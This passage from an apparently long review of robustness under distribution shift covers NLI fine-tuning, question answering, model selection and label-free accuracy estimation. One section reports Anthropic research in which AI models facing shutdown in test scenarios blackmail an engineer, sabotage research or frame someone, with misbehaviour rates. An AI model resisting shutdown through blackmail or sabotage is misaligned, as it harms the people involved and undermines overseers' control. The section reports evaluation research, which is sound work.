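| SciTail | Science exam questions | 74.7 | 53.7 | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | General sentence pairs | 71.2 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 50.7 | 68.2 | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| HANS | Pairs that mislead word-matching shortcuts | 59.3 | 61.5 | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | Pairs people wrote to fool earlier models | 53.0 | 68.3 | 53.0 | 65.4 |
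| PAWS | Pairs with much the same words, in a different order | 48.6 | 66.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |

After SNLI training, OPT 30B gets 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, which is no better than guessing. Anyone who tested it only on MNLI would conclude that it generalizes well.

The two largest models are within two points of each other in distribution, but OPT leads by 16 to 21 points on SciTail and OLMo2 by 18 to 20 on PAWS. Whatever their size, and after either kind of training, all OPT models beat every OLMo2 model on SciTail and lose to every OLMo2 model on PAWS. One possible explanation is that the pretraining data included some of the test sets. Boglioni and colleagues looked for signs of this, but most of their checks were inconclusive.

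### Correlations within a training run

To find out whether robustness to different shifts rises and falls together, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model at many checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. They pooled the checkpoints from three runs and calculated the partial correlation described earlier for each pair of test sets, using smooth curves as the baselines. They repeated this for every model and both training sets.

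The partial correlations between test sets followed no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The average correlation did not rise with model size, and training on MNLI instead of SNLI made no substantial difference. Using straight lines instead of curves for the baseline changed little, so the baseline's shape probably doesn't explain the result.

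During training, OPT's accuracy on the shifted test sets fluctuated unpredictably from one checkpoint to the next, while OLMo2's changed smoothly.

### How much the checkpoints can show

Comparing checkpoints is useful for deciding when to stop a training run. It is less useful for choosing between finished models, because checkpoints from the same run share their starting weights, training examples and most of their training history. Features that make one finished model more robust than another may hardly change within a run.

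Neighbouring checkpoints are also not independent. If a model is unusually good on HANS at one checkpoint, it will often still be so at the next. Suppose the residuals on each of two tests correlate at ρ from one checkpoint to the next, and this correlation fades steadily with distance. Then n checkpoints are worth roughly

n × (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)

independent ones. With an invented ρ of 0.9, 90 checkpoints count as about nine. A correlation between two tests would then have to exceed 0.67 to differ significantly from zero, instead of 0.21. Two series that drift slowly can easily produce a strong correlation of either sign by chance.

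Pooling three runs is also a problem because runs can differ greatly. OLMo2 32B trained on MNLI averages 81.8% on SNLI, with a spread of 24.8 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, two runs at 96% and one at 53% would produce nearly the same figures. A single failed run could then dominate the correlations for that model.

Many of the scores are also at chance. On WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, all four OPT models score between 46% and 53% after training on 128 examples from either source. The seven test sets form 21 pairs, and 15 of those include at least one of these three. When a model has learned nothing that helps on a test set, changes in its score between checkpoints are mostly noise. After training on MNLI, OLMo2 13B reached only 61% even on MNLI itself.

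Some of the variation in scores at chance level may come from how often the model answers yes. A checkpoint that answers yes more often will score higher on a test where yes is usually right and lower on one where no is usually right. This would produce a negative correlation between the two tests without any change in the model's ability to do either.

Seven models, two training sets and 21 pairs of tests give 294 correlations for each number of training examples. About 15 of them would look significant by chance even if the checkpoints were independent, so we should expect some correlations to change sign from one model to the next.

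Even without these correlations, the accuracy table shows that a model can do well on one shifted test set and fail on another. The partial correlations are evidence against a strong, general robustness that grows during fine-tuning, because that should have made them consistently positive across models. They can't rule out a moderate link hidden by noise. The least secure claim is that the sign of a correlation depends on the model. Checking whether the sign stays the same in new runs of the same model would be one way to test this.

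### Agreement that mostly reflects ordinary accuracy

Comparing separately trained models avoids the problem of overlapping checkpoints, but brings back differences in general quality. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 pretrained models on eight standard language tasks and tested them on 15 datasets with shifted distributions. The best model varied by task, with ELECTRA-large scoring highest on the shifted data for four tasks, T5-large for three and XLNet-large for one.

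Their published scores show how much of the agreement between shifts comes from ordinary accuracy. The eight tasks include MNLI, whose shifted tests include SNLI, and RTE, whose shifted tests are SciTail and HANS. Across the 19 models, average shifted accuracy on MNLI correlates with average shifted accuracy on RTE at 0.83. But in-distribution accuracy accounts for 96% of the variation in shifted accuracy on MNLI and 89% on RTE. After removing the variation explained by in-distribution accuracy, the correlation is 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.63.

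Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate classifier for each task, so these figures describe pretrained models as starting points. A model with high ordinary accuracy is a good choice for fine-tuning. Once that accuracy is known, unusual robustness after training on MNLI shows little sign of predicting unusual robustness after training on RTE.

A small model can also do much better on one shift than it does in general. T5-small ranks 16th of 19 on the shifted MNLI tests but second, behind T5-large, on the shifted tests for MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

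In the MRPC scores that Yang and colleagues list, in-distribution and shifted performance have a positive correlation of about 0.60, although the paper describes them as inversely related. MRPC is therefore not a good example of shifted performance falling as in-distribution performance rises.

### One trend in question answering, with exceptions

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these comparisons, covering more than 350 models. The models read a passage and answer a question about it. All the fine-tuned models were trained on SQuAD, a dataset based on Wikipedia, and most of the 15 shifted tests use other sources, such as Amazon reviews, news articles, medical papers and school textbooks. The score is F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

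Most fully fine-tuned models followed a single trend between their SQuAD score and their average score on the shifted test sets. Architecture did not affect the trend, size had little effect, and two training methods designed to improve robustness did not lift models above it. Most of the individual test sets showed similar trends. The scores of models that follow these trends must correlate closely across the shifted test sets, as they do for image classifiers that follow a line, but this doesn't show whether models with equal SQuAD scores would rank in the same order on each shifted test set.

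Models that had not been fine-tuned on SQuAD did better than the trend, whether they were given no examples or a few in the prompt. The best fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD than the best model given examples in the prompt, but the two had similar average scores under shift. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16, the models' SQuAD scores rose and their effective robustness fell, much as happened when OpenAI trained CLIP on ImageNet.

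Models without fine-tuning generally had no extra robustness on SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with search results, although GPT-J and OPT 175B still did better. Progress on SQuAD also brought smaller gains on SearchQA than on other tests. On DROP, which often requires arithmetic, scores rose quickly only after a model passed about 70 on SQuAD. A model chosen for its average robustness could therefore do poorly on a particular kind of question.

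### When lines bend or fall

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that many text benchmarks use shifts that are too mild. For instance, two popular datasets for classifying text as positive or negative both consist of film reviews. They built BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks, each with one training dataset and three shifted test sets chosen to be difficult and unlike the training data. They then varied model size, training length, the number of training examples and the number of trainable weights.

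For sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and most of the toxic comment tests, performance on the shifted test sets rose linearly with in-distribution performance. For question answering, it rose slowly at first and then faster. For natural language inference, it fell and then rose in most cases, forming a V. In the plotted example, from MNLI to ANLI, the whole V lies between about 28% and 38%. Guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%, so the V appears among models that have barely learned to handle the shifted test.

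AdvCivil, a set of online comments that a program altered to fool toxicity detectors, was the only test set on which models did consistently worse as they became better at judging ordinary comments. A detector chosen for its score on another toxicity test would therefore tend to do worse on AdvCivil.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the better detectors rely more on shortcuts that the alterations remove. Their figures for language models without fine-tuning show that a simpler cause can have the same effect.

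| Test | T0-3B, no examples | LLaMA-7B, examples in the prompt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (in distribution) | 10.6% | 89.7% | 100.3% |
| AdvCivil | 80.9% | 20.2% | 101.1% |
| Implicit Hate | 38.5% | 63.6% | 102.1% |
| ToxiGen | 44.2% | 59.7% | 103.8% |

T0's and LLaMA's accuracies add up to slightly more than 100% on every test, as they would if T0 called almost every comment toxic and LLaMA almost none. If so, T0 scored 80.9% on AdvCivil only because most comments there are toxic. The fine-tuned detectors may not differ in this way, but unless someone checks how often each model answers "toxic", a falling line between accuracies on tests with different shares of toxic comments is weak evidence about shortcuts.

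The same problem affects some apparent gains from training methods. EDA, which randomly edits the training sentences, raised accuracy on a set of legal contracts from 37.1% to 46.3% but lowered it on MNLI from 89.4% to 65.6%. T0 and another model without fine-tuning also scored 46.3% on the contracts, most likely because all three models gave the same answer to nearly every contract question.

FreeLB, a form of adversarial training for text, raised accuracy on AdvCivil from 57.5% to 63.6% and lowered it by 1 to 2 points on the other two shifted toxicity tests. But elsewhere Yuan and colleagues report 50.7% on AdvCivil for the same model without FreeLB. The unexplained difference between the two baseline figures is larger than FreeLB's gain, so it is uncertain whether FreeLB trades robustness to some shifts for robustness to another.

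They also compared small fine-tuned models with text-davinci-003, a large OpenAI model of the time, which was given only a few examples in its prompt. Across sentiment, inference and question answering, the large model did worse on all three in-distribution tests but better on seven of the nine shifted ones. The two shifted tests where it did worse were a set of inference pairs and a set of questions about news articles. Nobody outside OpenAI had seen the model's training data, so it is hard to say which of these tests were really shifts for it.

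### Tests of the same ability that rank models differently

Even tests designed to measure the same thing can give conflicting results. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) studied compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In SCAN, one of their four data sets, a model has to translate "turn left after jump twice" into the actions jump, jump, turn left. SCAN's creators produced a shift by splitting the data so that the test set contains, for example, longer commands than any in training or a verb in combinations that never occurred there. Boglioni and colleagues name this study as the closest earlier work to their own, though they describe its task as natural language inference.

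Sun and colleagues trained six kinds of model on 18 such splits, a few of which were ordinary random splits. They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how similar the model rankings were on two splits. The average was 0.22, which means that a given pair of models came in the same order on two splits about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7. Repeating a split with different random seeds gave a correlation of 0.76, or about 88% agreement, so unstable training explains only part of the disagreement between splits.

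Sun and colleagues did not control for in-distribution accuracy. Omitting this control usually makes agreement look stronger in a mixed collection of models, and many of their highest correlations were indeed between a random split and a compositional one. The low average is therefore notable. Six models are too few to measure any single correlation well, but the average over 153 pairs is more informative, even though the pairs share models and data.

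The source of the text mattered at least as much as the kind of generalization. Splits of the same data set by different rules had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.32 for splits of different data sets by the same rule. When all four data sets tested generalization to longer examples, the average was only 0.16. Data sets written by people agreed more closely with each other (0.54) than those generated by a program (0.22).

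Model rankings can change a lot within a single data set. On Spider, where models translate English questions into database queries, BART scored lowest of the six models on the random split (32.7%) and on longer queries (7.4%). But it came second on queries with unfamiliar structures (21.6%), while the four models below it scored under 5%. Accuracy on the random split can't explain that result, since BART's was the lowest.

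Sun and colleagues replaced some words with invented ones, and this change alone altered the ranking of the models. The two pretrained models, BART and T5, lost much of their accuracy, while the others did not. The correlation between results on the original and altered versions was at most 0.69, and on SCAN it was below 0.3. Some of the pretrained models' apparent skill at combining familiar parts was probably knowledge of the words from pretraining.

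### Tests of conduct in AI assistants

All the tests so far measure whether a model gives the right answer. Developers of AI assistants also test conduct, such as whether a model lies or causes harm when it has a reason to. They want to know whether a good result on one of these tests extends to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this question at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

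Researchers started from a test in which earlier Claude models had done badly. The model works on its own in a fictional company, learns that it is about to be shut down, and could prevent this by blackmailing an engineer. In two similar tests, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three tests.

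| Extra training | Tokens, in millions | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which the assistant does not misbehave | 30 | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more reasoning about ethics and values | 30 | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice | 3 | about 1% |

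The last two rows are the most useful for comparing tests. Both models almost never misbehaved on the three tests, so their scores were too close to tell them apart. They differed on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a broader range of misconduct. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on that audit, while training on situations like the tests did not reduce misconduct on separate audits of this kind.

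The advice conversations look much less like the tests, because the user has to make the decision and the assistant only comments on it. Kutasov and colleagues think these conversations work because they teach the reasons for good conduct. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The experiment does not fully separate the effect of explaining reasons from the effect of better or more varied examples.

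Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's released models, shows the same gap. It was trained on situations like the tests and had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on situations like the tests.

Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AI systems behaving well, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not target that test. In a separate experiment, models trained on constitution documents also did better on a light version of the audit, and the gains lasted through subsequent reinforcement learning.

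Among the experimental models trained on these documents, those with better scores on the blackmail test also gave better answers to open-ended questions about Claude's values, which is a quite different test of conduct. The models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text improved the blackmail scores, so the amount of training may be a common cause of both results, like in-distribution accuracy in the earlier studies. Kutasov and colleagues do not report whether the two scores also agree among models with the same amount of training.

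The evidence comes from one company's models and audits, and most of the experiments used versions of Claude that newer ones have since replaced. The clearest finding is that a good score means less when the training resembled the test. A good score on a test unlike the training was more informative, though the researchers caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations.

Training before fine-tuning can also matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of their intended behaviour, then gave them identical fine-tuning. Models trained on different specifications could adopt different values. This resembles underspecification, except that the difference comes from earlier training instead of the random seed. A test that stays close to the fine-tuning examples might not reveal the difference.

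## Using one shifted test set to choose a model for another

A correlation between models' performance on two shifts helps a developer only if it leads to a better choice of model. How much it helps depends on how strong the correlation is, how many models there are to choose from, and how much those models differ on the untested shift.

### What a correlation is worth

Call the shift with a test set A and the untested one B. Rescale the models' scores on each so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose they follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r. A model's score on B is then

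b = r·a + √(1 − r²)·e,

where a is its score on A and e is random variation unrelated to a. Choosing the model with the highest a has no effect on e, which still averages zero. This gives the rule used earlier for blurred and pixelated images, with the gain measured against picking a model at random:

expected gain on B = r × E[max of n] × (standard deviation on B),

where E[max of n] is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution. The formula in Cook (2022), *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives it as n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx, where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the area to its left. It is about 1.54 for ten models and 2.25 for fifty.

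The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.7 points on B, which is how much the fifty ResNet-50 copies varied on motion-blurred photographs. Gains are in percentage points.

| Correlation between A and B | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 50 | Chance that the best of 50 on A is below average on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 1.26 | under 1% |
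| 1 (same as testing on B) | 1.08 | 1.57 | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the developer gains less than half a point and has a one in four chance of choosing a worse than average model. Training more copies helps less than using a more relevant test. Going from ten models to fifty raises the gain by less than 50%, while going from a correlation of 0.3 to 0.8 multiplies it by 2.7. At 0.3, the developer would need more than 25,000 models to match the gain from choosing the best of ten at 0.8, even if scores still followed a bell curve that far from the average.

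Noise in test A weakens the correlation and so reduces the gain. If half the variance in scores on A is noise, the gain from choosing among fifty models at a true correlation of 0.8 falls from 1.26 points to 0.89.

### Choosing training settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ways of making such a choice. They used seven image collections, each divided into several sources, such as drawing styles or camera locations. They kept one source as the target and trained on the others. For each of nine training methods, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and chose among them in three ways:

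- Ordinary selection takes the network with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the training sources.
- Left-out selection trains without one of the training sources, tests on that source, and repeats this for each training source in turn. It then takes the settings with the best average and retrains with them on all the training sources.
- Target selection takes the network with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the target. A developer without labelled target data can't do this, but it gives a rough idea of how much a better choice could achieve.

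They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table shows plain training's accuracy on the target, in per cent.

| Data | Ordinary selection | Left-out selection | Target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
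| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet (six drawing and photographic styles) | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

Choosing models by testing on a left-out source gave worse results than choosing with ordinary test data, by an average of 2 to 5 points for each of the nine methods. For plain training, most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, and without it the difference shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. In Colored MNIST, the relation between colour and label changes from source to source, so settings that suit the left-out source can be wrong for the target. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) also reports that choosing with ordinary test data gave better results for most existing methods, on four of the same collections.

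Even target selection beat ordinary selection by only about two points on average. On most of these collections, the 20 combinations of settings may not have differed enough for the choice to matter much. Terra Incognita is an exception. A gain of 5.5 points was possible there, but neither of the other two ways of choosing achieved it.

How a model is chosen can also change which training method looks best. On Colored MNIST, IRM (which seeks features that work equally well in every source) matched plain training at 51.8% under ordinary selection. Under target selection, it reached 70.2%, almost 12 points ahead of plain training. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that such differences arise because ordinary selection favours networks that use a shortcut when the training and validation pictures both contain it.

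### Choosing at one hospital for another

Left-out selection has a disadvantage, because the networks it tests have seen less data than the final one. A developer can avoid this by setting aside a shifted test set that would not have been part of the training data anyway. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) did this in *WILDS* for most of their ten data sets, including Camelyon17, the tissue images from five hospitals. They trained on images from three hospitals, used a fourth hospital's images to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and tested the result on images from the fifth, which they had picked because its images looked the most different.

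Plain training averaged 65.8% accuracy at the fifth hospital when models were chosen by accuracy at the three training hospitals, and 70.3% when they were chosen by accuracy at the fourth. This gain of 4.5 points is the largest on the six data sets where the two ways of choosing were compared, but with ten training runs each, its standard error is about 2.5 points, so it could be due to chance. Choosing by the fourth hospital also lowered accuracy at the training hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2%. On wildlife photographs and satellite images, choosing on shifted data raised the score by about one point. It made no difference for poverty maps, product reviews or computer code.

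Comparing training methods at the fourth hospital would have been misleading. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent over ten seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | Training hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.2 (5.2) | 84.9 (3.1) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| GroupDRO | 93.7 (5.2) | 85.5 (2.2) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| IRM | 91.6 (7.7) | 86.2 (1.4) | 64.2 (8.1) |
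| CORAL | 95.4 (3.6) | 86.2 (1.4) | 59.5 (7.7) |

CORAL, which makes features from different hospitals more alike, tied for first at the fourth hospital. A developer who chose it for that result would have had the lowest-scoring method at the fifth, almost 11 points behind plain training. The differences at the fourth hospital are small enough to be chance, but the gap between CORAL and plain training at the fifth is more than three times its standard error.

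The choice of seed matters as much as the choice of method. Plainly trained networks' accuracy at the fifth hospital has a standard deviation of 6.4 points across seeds, so the best of ten should be about 10 points better than average. By the selection formula, choosing among them with a test that has a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy there would gain only about 3 of those points. Koh and colleagues note that some networks do well at all the hospitals but that "we cannot reliably choose these models from just the training/validation set". The networks' accuracy varied much less at the fourth hospital, partly because training stopped at the point where they did best there.

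Adding a small amount of data from the target hospital improved accuracy more than any of these choices. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Accuracy still varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also reports a gap between the two hospitals. A network of the same architecture, chosen by its accuracy at the training hospitals, scored 96.6% there, but 78.7% at one of the two and 67.3% at the other.

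### Which measurements predict accuracy under another shift

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison of possible selection tests. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. Their 36 data sets cover ten tasks and form 172 pairs, each with one data set for training and another as the shifted target. For each pair, they calculated the rank correlation between a measurement and accuracy on the target, then averaged the correlations so that every task counted equally.

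Among the measurements that need only in-distribution data, in-distribution accuracy was the best predictor of target accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.49. Accuracy on corrupted copies of the same pictures had a correlation of 0.44. But after the researchers removed the part of target accuracy that in-distribution accuracy predicts, the remainder had a correlation of only 0.01 with accuracy on the corrupted copies. Accuracy under adversarial attack and calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy) also added little or nothing to the prediction.

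Wenzel and colleagues also measured each network's average accuracy on shifted data sets other than the target. For example, when a network had trained on photographs and the target was sketches, they used paintings and cartoons. This average predicted target accuracy better than in-distribution accuracy did, and it still added significant information once in-distribution accuracy was known. They call it the most reliable method they tested for choosing a model.

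The adjusted correlations differ slightly from the partial correlations used so far. Wenzel and colleagues removed in-distribution accuracy from the target score but not from the measurement, which pulls the result towards zero. Corrupted accuracy has an average correlation of 0.68 with in-distribution accuracy, so this shrinks its figure by only about a quarter, which doesn't explain a value as low as 0.01. This adjustment may make the figures for the other shifted data sets too low.

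Results on corrupted images predicted target accuracy better when networks trained on artificial pictures, such as sketches or simulated scenes, and then classified photographs than when they did the reverse. If a network's ordinary ImageNet accuracy was already known, its robustness on ImageNet stress tests did little to improve predictions of how well it would handle shifts in its new task.

The favourable result for other shifted data sets comes from only six of the ten tasks, because the four from WILDS, including Camelyon17, have no second shifted set. The shifted sets used for prediction also belong to the same task as the target and are often closely related to it. For example, one task uses simulated pictures of the interiors of ten car models, so a developer would choose a network by its results on eight of the cars before using it in another. That is easier than using blurred photographs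 to choose a classifier for foreign shop fronts, and an average over eight test sets is more informative than a result on one.

Results on one task were also a poor predictor of results on another. On many pairs, nearly all the networks had almost the same in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy on the target. Wenzel and colleagues write that in these cases the networks' ranking seemed largely random from pair to pair.

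They also looked for a few factors that could explain all the measurements. One factor explained most of the variation in accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and attacked images, while another appeared only in the measurements on naturally shifted data. Because they had averaged each network's results over all the shifted test sets in a task, this analysis can't show whether natural shifts share one factor or have several.

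### Why the experiments disagree about shifted validation data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that choosing models by their performance on a left-out source worked worse than using ordinary data, whereas Wenzel and colleagues found that other shifted sets were the best guide. The two experiments differ in at least three ways. Wenzel and colleagues tested the finished network on the other shifted sets, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested substitutes trained on less data. Wenzel and colleagues also compared networks with different architectures and fine-tuning methods, which probably differ more than the 20 settings of one training method compared in the earlier study. Finally, they did not use Colored MNIST, which accounted for most of the left-out source's disadvantage in that study.

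The WILDS results fall in between. Koh and colleagues tested finished networks, as Wenzel and colleagues did, but tried only a few settings of a single architecture for each data set. Choosing among them on shifted data helped a little or not at all. Choosing this way therefore seems most useful when the models differ widely and the available shift closely resembles the one that matters. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) still describes model selection as a fundamental open problem.

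### Choosing without labels

Sometimes a developer has pictures from the new setting but no labels for them. Several methods try to estimate accuracy from a model's answers alone. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten of them on 1,444 models and 29 shifted data sets. Four did relatively well overall:

- ATC finds a confidence threshold on ordinary labelled pictures and counts how many of the new pictures exceed it.
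- Agreement measures how often different models give the same answer.
- NI measures how often a model keeps its answer when the picture changes slightly.
- COTT compares the labels a model predicts on the new pictures with the true labels in ordinary validation data.

The table shows the rank correlation between each method's estimate and the models' true accuracy on ten of the data sets.

| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | NI | COTT |
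|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| NICO++ | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
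| CheXpert (chest X-rays), ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. The methods clearly failed on tissue images, chest X-rays and some wildlife photographs. But these four methods also did well on several natural shifts, including ObjectNet and NICO++. Methods don't always do well on corruptions either, since only four of the ten had a correlation above 0.7 on ImageNet-C.

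Ordinary (in-distribution) accuracy may explain many of the successes. The ImageNet models are 109 public networks with different architectures, and Yu and colleagues did not control for differences in their ordinary accuracy. On ImageNetV2, ATC has a correlation of 0.99 with true accuracy, but Miller and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy alone predicts true accuracy almost perfectly there. A method could therefore do very well in this test without helping a developer choose between models with the same ordinary accuracy. On Camelyon17, where ordinary accuracy is a poor guide, two of the four methods tended to prefer the worse models.

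The strong negative correlations for COTT probably come from the mix of labels in the test sets rather than from the models' behaviour. The CelebA test set contains only blond men, so a model that gets every answer right predicts "blond" every time. That is a very different mix of labels from the one in the ordinary validation data, and COTT treats the difference as a sign of low accuracy. The CheXpert test set also has only one correct answer, because all its patients are ill. Yu and colleagues instead attribute the failures on such groups to models that use shortcuts and are too confident in the resulting answers, and this may explain why other methods fail.

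So a method for choosing models can work under one shift and fail under another. A developer who trusted COTT because of its 0.99 correlation on corrupted pictures, and used it to choose among the 30 chest X-ray models, would probably pick one of the worst. The exact size of that reversal is uncertain because the 30 models come from only six combinations of architecture and pretraining, with five seeds each.

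## One trait or many separate ones

In experiments so far, correlations between robustness to different shifts range from strongly positive to strongly negative. These results can be compared with what each view predicts, which is consistently positive correlations if robustness is one trait and correlations near zero if it is a set of unrelated skills.

### Robustness as a single trait

Suppose each model m has some amount of general robustness, g(m). Take the model's effective robustness on shift s and rescale it to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the models. In the one-trait model, this score is

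z(m, s) = λ(s) · g(m) + √(1 − λ(s)²) · u(m, s).

The loading λ(s) measures how much success on shift s depends on the general trait. The term u(m, s) covers everything specific to that shift and is unrelated to g or to the specific part of any other shift. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed this kind of model in 1904 to explain why pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others.

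Because two shifts have only g in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings. For any four shifts a, b, c and d, it follows that

r(a,b) · r(c,d) = r(a,c) · r(b,d) = r(a,d) · r(b,c),

since each product contains all four loadings once. In an invented example, the loadings are 0.9 for noise, 0.8 for blur, 0.6 for fog and 0.5 for reduced contrast. The last column of the table belongs to the rival model below.

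| Pair of shifts | One trait | Two separate invariances |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and blur | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fog and contrast | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Noise and fog | 0.54 | 0 |
| Blur and contrast | 0.40 | 0 |
| Noise and contrast | 0.45 | 0 |
| Blur and fog | 0.48 | 0 |

With one trait, the three products of correlations, 0.72 × 0.30, 0.54 × 0.40 and 0.45 × 0.48, all equal 0.216. The check needs at least four shifts because some choice of loadings can usually match three positive correlations exactly. Independent noise in the tests shrinks all three products by the same factor, so it can't make them unequal.

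General robustness requires positive loadings as well as the equation. The equation would also hold if fog and contrast had negative loadings, and then every gain on noise would come with a loss on fog.

### Robustness as separate invariances

In the rival model, each shift tests one of several unrelated invariances, such as ignoring fine detail or ignoring changes in a picture's broad pattern. The formula stays the same, except that g(m) is now how much model m has of the invariance that the shift tests. Shifts that test the same invariance correlate, and all other pairs have a correlation of zero. In the example, noise and blur test one invariance, and fog and contrast test another, so the three products are 0.216, 0 and 0.

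The one-trait and separate-invariances models are two points on a scale given by ρ, the correlation between the two invariances. One trait corresponds to ρ = 1 and separate invariances to ρ = 0, while a negative ρ means a trade-off between them. The correlation between noise and fog is 0.54ρ.

A fair test of the separate-invariances model has to group the shifts before anyone sees the correlations, because grouping them afterward makes the model too easy to defend. Grouping shifts by how similar they look is not reliable either, since networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise.

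### Checking the equation on ImageNet models

The correlations that Taori and colleagues published for their ImageNet models can be used to test the one-trait model. They are based on effective robustness, so differences in ordinary accuracy should not inflate them. Two of the natural tests are ImageNetV2 and neighbouring video frames from ImageNet-Vid, and two of the synthetic ones are brightness and Gaussian noise. If one trait explained the correlations among these four tests, pairing each natural test with a synthetic one and multiplying the two correlations would give the same product for either pairing. Pairing ImageNetV2 with brightness (0.56) and the video frames with noise (0.71) gives 0.40, while pairing ImageNetV2 with noise (0.08) and the video frames with brightness (0.22) gives 0.02. With more than a hundred models, chance is an unlikely explanation for such a large difference,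 even though some of the models are closely related.

These four tests are among the most contrasting in the published set, so they rule out a single trait behind all the tests but not one behind a smaller group. Replacing noise with blur and the video frames with ObjectNet gives products of 0.22 and 0.20, which is close to what a single trait would give.

### The cases side by side

The next table compares results from the previous sections, including the seed experiments (D'Amour et al.), the blur test (Hendrycks et al.), the attribute shifts (Jeon et al.) and the text experiments (Boglioni et al.). "Accuracy" means in-distribution accuracy.

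| Shifts compared | What varied between models | Accuracy removed? | Link | Which model fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image corruptions, ResNet-50 copies | Seed | Not needed, nearly equal | No clear correlation | Separate |
| Text stress tests, BERT copies | Seed | Not needed, nearly equal | Weak, except between tests of the same bias | Separate |
| ImageNetV2 and corruptions | Architecture, method and data | Yes | 0.24 | Separate |
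| Artificial and real blur | Mostly training method | Yes | About 0.97 | Either |
| Noise and fog | Noise in training | No, but it fell by less than 3 points | Large gains on noise, an 18-point loss on fog | Separate, with a trade-off |
| Three attribute shifts | Training method | No | Augmentation helped under all three | One trait |
| Diversity and correlation shift | Training method | No | −0.08 | Separate |
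| Unusual background and unusual object | Training method | No | −0.49 | Separate, with a trade-off |
| Five natural shifts, CLIP and a ResNet-101 | Training data, objective and architecture | Yes, equal on ImageNet | CLIP ahead on all five | One trait |
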